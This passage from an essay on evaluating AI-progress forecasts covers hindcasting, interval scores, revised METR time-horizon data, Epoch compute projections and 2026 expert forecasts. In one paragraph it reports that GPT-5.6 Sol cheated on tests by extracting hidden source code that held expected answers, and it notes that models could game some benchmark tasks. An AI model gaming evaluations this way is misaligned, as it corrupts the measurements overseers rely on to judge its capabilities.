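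3. At each date, hide everything published later, including corrections to older data.
4. Derive the distribution by the written rules and forecast a few fixed distances ahead.
5. Record the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability. Over many forecasts, good 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes. If coverage is poor, the percentiles at which outcomes fall in the forecast distributions help to show why. Too many outcomes in both tails mean that the distributions are too narrow. If nearly all outcomes are above the median, the distributions are centred too low.

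Coverage alone rewards vagueness, because a wide enough interval contains everything. The *interval score* corrects for this by adding a penalty for misses to the width. For a 95% interval, it is

width + 40 × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

and lower is better. In the 11-point example, the fixed line's interval for 2030 is 1.9 OOM wide and the random walk's is 3.7. The narrower one scores better if both contain the outcome, but worse if it misses by even 0.1 OOM.

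Hindcasts can test only the parts of a distribution that come from rules. A forecaster who knows what happened in 2025 can't reliably reconstruct the judgment they would have made in 2022, so testing the parts that come from judgment requires forecasts recorded at the time.

### Counting independent tests

Even ten independent tests provide little evidence about whether a 90% interval has the right coverage. A correct 90% interval will contain seven or fewer of the ten outcomes about 7% of the time, and an interval whose true coverage is only 70% will contain nine or ten of them about 15% of the time.

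Forecasts of one series are rarely independent. Suppose someone makes a five-year forecast every year from 2015 to 2020 and shocks persist. Forecasts made a year apart share four of their five yearly shocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.8. The six forecasts give about as much information on the average error as 1.6 independent ones. Hits and misses are a little less correlated than the errors, but six hits in a row would still be weak evidence. Farmer and Lafond simulated datasets to allow for this kind of overlap.

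Outcomes tested from the same starting date share any error in the fitted trend. Malo and colleagues found that all eight later frontier models beat the trend fitted to 2023 and 2024, but if that trend line was too flat, all eight would probably be above it. The result is good evidence that the line was too low in 2025 and 2026, but it is close to a single test of the method that produced the line.

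### Later knowledge in old data

Revised data can make a hindcast look better than any real forecast could have been. A forecaster in February 2025 might have estimated the trend from the growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On METR's original task suite, these models had time horizons of 5.4 and 56 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 211 days and a time horizon of about 185 minutes a year later. On the revised suite, they had time horizons of 3.5 and 60 minutes, which shortens the doubling time to 174 days and raises the forecast to 257 minutes, nearly 40% higher. The forecaster could not have made the second forecast in February 2025, because the revised measurements date from January 2026.

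METR changed or dropped tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily game them. Some of those faults may have become obvious only once stronger models attempted the tasks. The test should therefore use the data as it stood on each forecast date, which requires keeping dated copies. The outcome should then be on the same scale as the forecast, which may mean measuring a few old models again on the new suite.

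A subtler leak comes from the choice of measure. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, so a hindcast from 2023 tests a forecast that nobody could have made at the time. By March 2025, researchers had also seen that the measure produced a fairly straight line.

### The time-horizon trend after February 2025

METR's revised time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is 60 minutes. The table projects it forward using the doubling time of 196 days estimated from the full series. The projected range reflects only the interval for that doubling time, 162 to 223 days.

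| Model | Released | Trend forecast (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | Ratio to central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 72 (70–75) | 121 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 107 (100–121) | 214 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 158 (140–193) | 320 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 204 (176–264) | 719 | 3.5 |

All four estimates are above the range, even though the test slightly favored the distribution. METR published that slope interval in January 2026, using data that included 2025 models. Kwa and colleagues' earlier interval of 166 to 240 days gives 163 to 254 minutes for February 2026.

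The change of task suite explains little of the miss. It raised the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, so measured growth between the two is only 3% higher than on the old suite. But it raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. If it also raised the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 55%, the old suite would have given about 460 minutes, still nearly twice the top of the range.

Measurement error matters more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

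The lower end of that interval, 318 minutes, is still above the forecast range. When METR both left out the public tasks and adjusted for noisy task lengths, the estimates fell to between 309 and 336 minutes, depending on the curve, still just above the range. But a fair test has to allow for errors in both models' measurements. If we use the side of each model's interval that would shrink the miss and treat the errors as independent, the gap between 204 and 719 minutes is about 2.4 standard deviations. Measurement error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the scatter of individual models around the trend makes it somewhat less unlikely.

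The slope interval was never meant to cover that error or scatter, so the failure comes mainly from using it as a forecast interval. Shorter windows did better. The fit since 2023 gives 266 to 564 minutes for February 2026, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives about 900 minutes. But both fits include most of the models they would be predicting.

Later outcomes are harder to score. METR's suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR reported Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". That lower bound is still enough to show that the full-series range for April 2026 was too low, since it ends below six hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate runs from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat, and METR considers none of these figures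 reliable. In one example from METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Forecasters need a rule for such cases in advance, because dropping every model that is too capable to measure would remove the largest misses from the record.

### Epoch's compute projection for 2025

In 2022, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use 7.9e25 operations (10^25.90), with a range of 2.1e25 to 1.4e26 (10^25.33 to 10^26.14). Whether the projection was right depends on what "2025" means.

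At the start of that year, the largest run in Epoch's database was Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5e25, which is inside the range and a little below the median. In February, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch later put at roughly 5e26, or 6 times the median and 3.6 times the upper end. Grok 4, released in July, has a similar estimate, so the projection also fails for the end of the year. Developers did not publish these figures, but Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 would have to be too high by a factor of at least 3.6 for the true value to fall within the range.

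Epoch's formula counts years from 2022, so the row for 2025 most naturally means three years after the starting level. If that level describes the beginning of 2022, the projection passed. Someone who read the row as the largest model released during 2025 would conclude that it clearly failed. With compute doubling every six months, a one-year difference in interpretation shifts the comparison by 0.6 OOM, which is more than the 0.24 OOM between the median and the upper end of the range.

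The range extends more than twice as far below the median as above it. Simulated growth could slow towards Moore's law at some point but could not speed up, and the starting level was fixed. One lucky or unusually ambitious developer was therefore enough to push the record above the range.

### Forecasts that people recorded in 2026

Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on January 14, 2026, and revisited it about a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. The longest measured time horizon in January was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought recent growth might be faster, so she raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

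METR then measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that agents' time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

METR's next major update came in November 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a suite with new and longer tasks. If they are right, a model released in September had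 already reached Cotra's original 80th percentile. At that pace, the time horizon would reach about 85 hours at the end of December, between her two forecasts.

A well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome at or above the 80th percentile a fifth of the time, so this result doesn't discredit her forecast. How quickly she abandoned it is more informative. One noisy measurement changed her estimate by a factor of four, which suggests that her January distribution had left out much of her uncertainty about the trend.

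The Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave a 50% chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

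Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, so eight hours was 2.8 doublings away. Reaching eight hours in mid-2030 implies a doubling time of 19 months, three times the slow full-series figure. The superforecasters' date implies a doubling time of about 10 months. By April, a newer model had reached 3.1 hours at 80% success and 17.4 hours at 50%. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% time horizon of about 7 hours, close to the eight-hour threshold in the autumn of 2026.

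That calculation is rough, and the ratio may have changed with the new tasks. But the experts' median would be about right only if the threshold were much further away than it looks. The panel's results are also a reason not to assume that judgment will widen or correct a fitted trend. Extending the slowest published trend gave mid-2027, which was earlier than the median in all three groups.

### Trends that held or slowed

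Fast progress in 2025 and 2026 makes it easy to find forecasts that were too low, but some extrapolations of training compute were too high. If the 3.4-month doubling time that Amodei and Hernandez reported in 2018 had continued for five years, compute would have grown about 200,000-fold. At the 4.2x a year that Epoch later measured for the period after the 2018 slowdown, it grew about 1,300-fold. An extrapolation from 2020 also overestimated Gemini Ultra's training compute, as described earlier.

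Epoch's 2024 estimate that training compute for frontier models grows 4x to 5x a year has held up fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, the record grew 25-fold, or 5.3x a year. No model had a clearly larger estimate by the end of 2025, so the rate over the whole period was 3.2x a year. Records come in jumps, so a test favors a faster trend if it ends just after a jump than if it ends just before the next one. A forecaster should fix the test dates in advance or average over several.

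METR said in January 2026 that growth in time horizons during 2025 had been "consistent with historical trends". The doubling time for the whole series had stayed near seven months, but this is a weak test because the fit included the new models and the oldest models strongly influence its slope. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, by contrast, the time horizon doubled about every 113 days.

There is better evidence that the post-2023 trend held. Malo and colleagues used models released up to April 2026 to extrapolate the trend to a 40-hour time horizon around December 2026. GPT-6 Astra apparently reached that level in September, less than one doubling time early. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is also just inside METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for the fit since 2023.

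The result applies to tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes weaker results from the same update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of AI's ability to do research can therefore be wrong even if its time-horizon input was accurate.

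### Changing the distribution after a miss

To estimate how much to widen the distribution, the forecaster can divide each error by its forecast standard deviation, then take the root mean square of these ratios. A value of 2 means that the errors were typically twice as large as the forecast implied, so the standard deviation should double. But this multiplier is itself an estimate. The figures in the table apply to independent, normally distributed errors centred on zero.

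| Independent errors | 95% range for the true multiplier, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45–32 |
| 3 | 0.57–3.7 |
| 10 | 0.70–1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80–1.3 |

Widening the distribution works badly when the errors are all on one side. The slope-only forecast for February 2026 missed by 12 standard deviations. Multiplying its spread by 12 gives a 95% range of 17 minutes to 40 hours, which contains the outcome. But the widened forecast also gives a one-in-six chance to an impossible result, that the record would fall below the 60 minutes already reached.

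The size of the error can also depend on the length of the forecast. Suppose a forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 after 11 months. If the level had jumped once, the forecast would still be too low by a factor of 3.5 after 22 months. If growth had become permanently faster, it would be too low by a factor of about 12. A forecaster who applies an error ratio from one forecast length to another has to decide which of these happened.

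Starting the fit in 2023 or 2024 would have brought the forecast closer to the result for Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project made a similar change in April 2026. The pace reported in November is slightly faster than both of their new medians.

A forecaster who picks the window after seeing the miss can't test it on the data that prompted the change, because the new window will fit those data. Testing whether it forecasts better requires fresh data. It is safer to hindcast a general rule, such as always using the latest three years, at every past date. Such a rule would have adapted to the recent acceleration, but it would also have extrapolated the rapid growth in compute just before the 2018 slowdown. With one or two changes of pace in each series, the hindcasts can't determine the best window length.

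Suppose the forecaster in February 2025 had allowed for a break in the trend by giving a 10% weight to growth at twice the full-series rate, starting immediately. The outcome would have been at about the 96th percentile of the mixture, instead of far outside the distribution without the break. With measurement error included, the Opus 4.6 result would raise the weight on faster growth from 10% to about two thirds. Unlike widening the distribution, adding a break puts the extra probability on outcomes the forecaster has a reason to expect.

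However, it is easy to choose the break that would have corrected the last forecast. A slowdown deserves the same consideration, even if progress was recently faster than forecast. Evidence about what caused a break can help in estimating its size and duration. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a forecaster who models that acceleration as a break should probably change the rate of algorithmic progress and not the growth of compute. The acceleration and the faster time-horizon trend may have the same cause, so it would be a mistake to count them as two separate breaks.

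With so few independent cases, forecasters will have to choose between these repairs partly by judgment. They can take a typical error size from other technologies, but none of the series that Farmer and Lafond studied improved as fast as AI training compute. Forecasters can also improve the next test by publishing the full distribution now, along with the exact date, the version of the data they will use to judge the outcome, and how they will treat models that nobody can measure.
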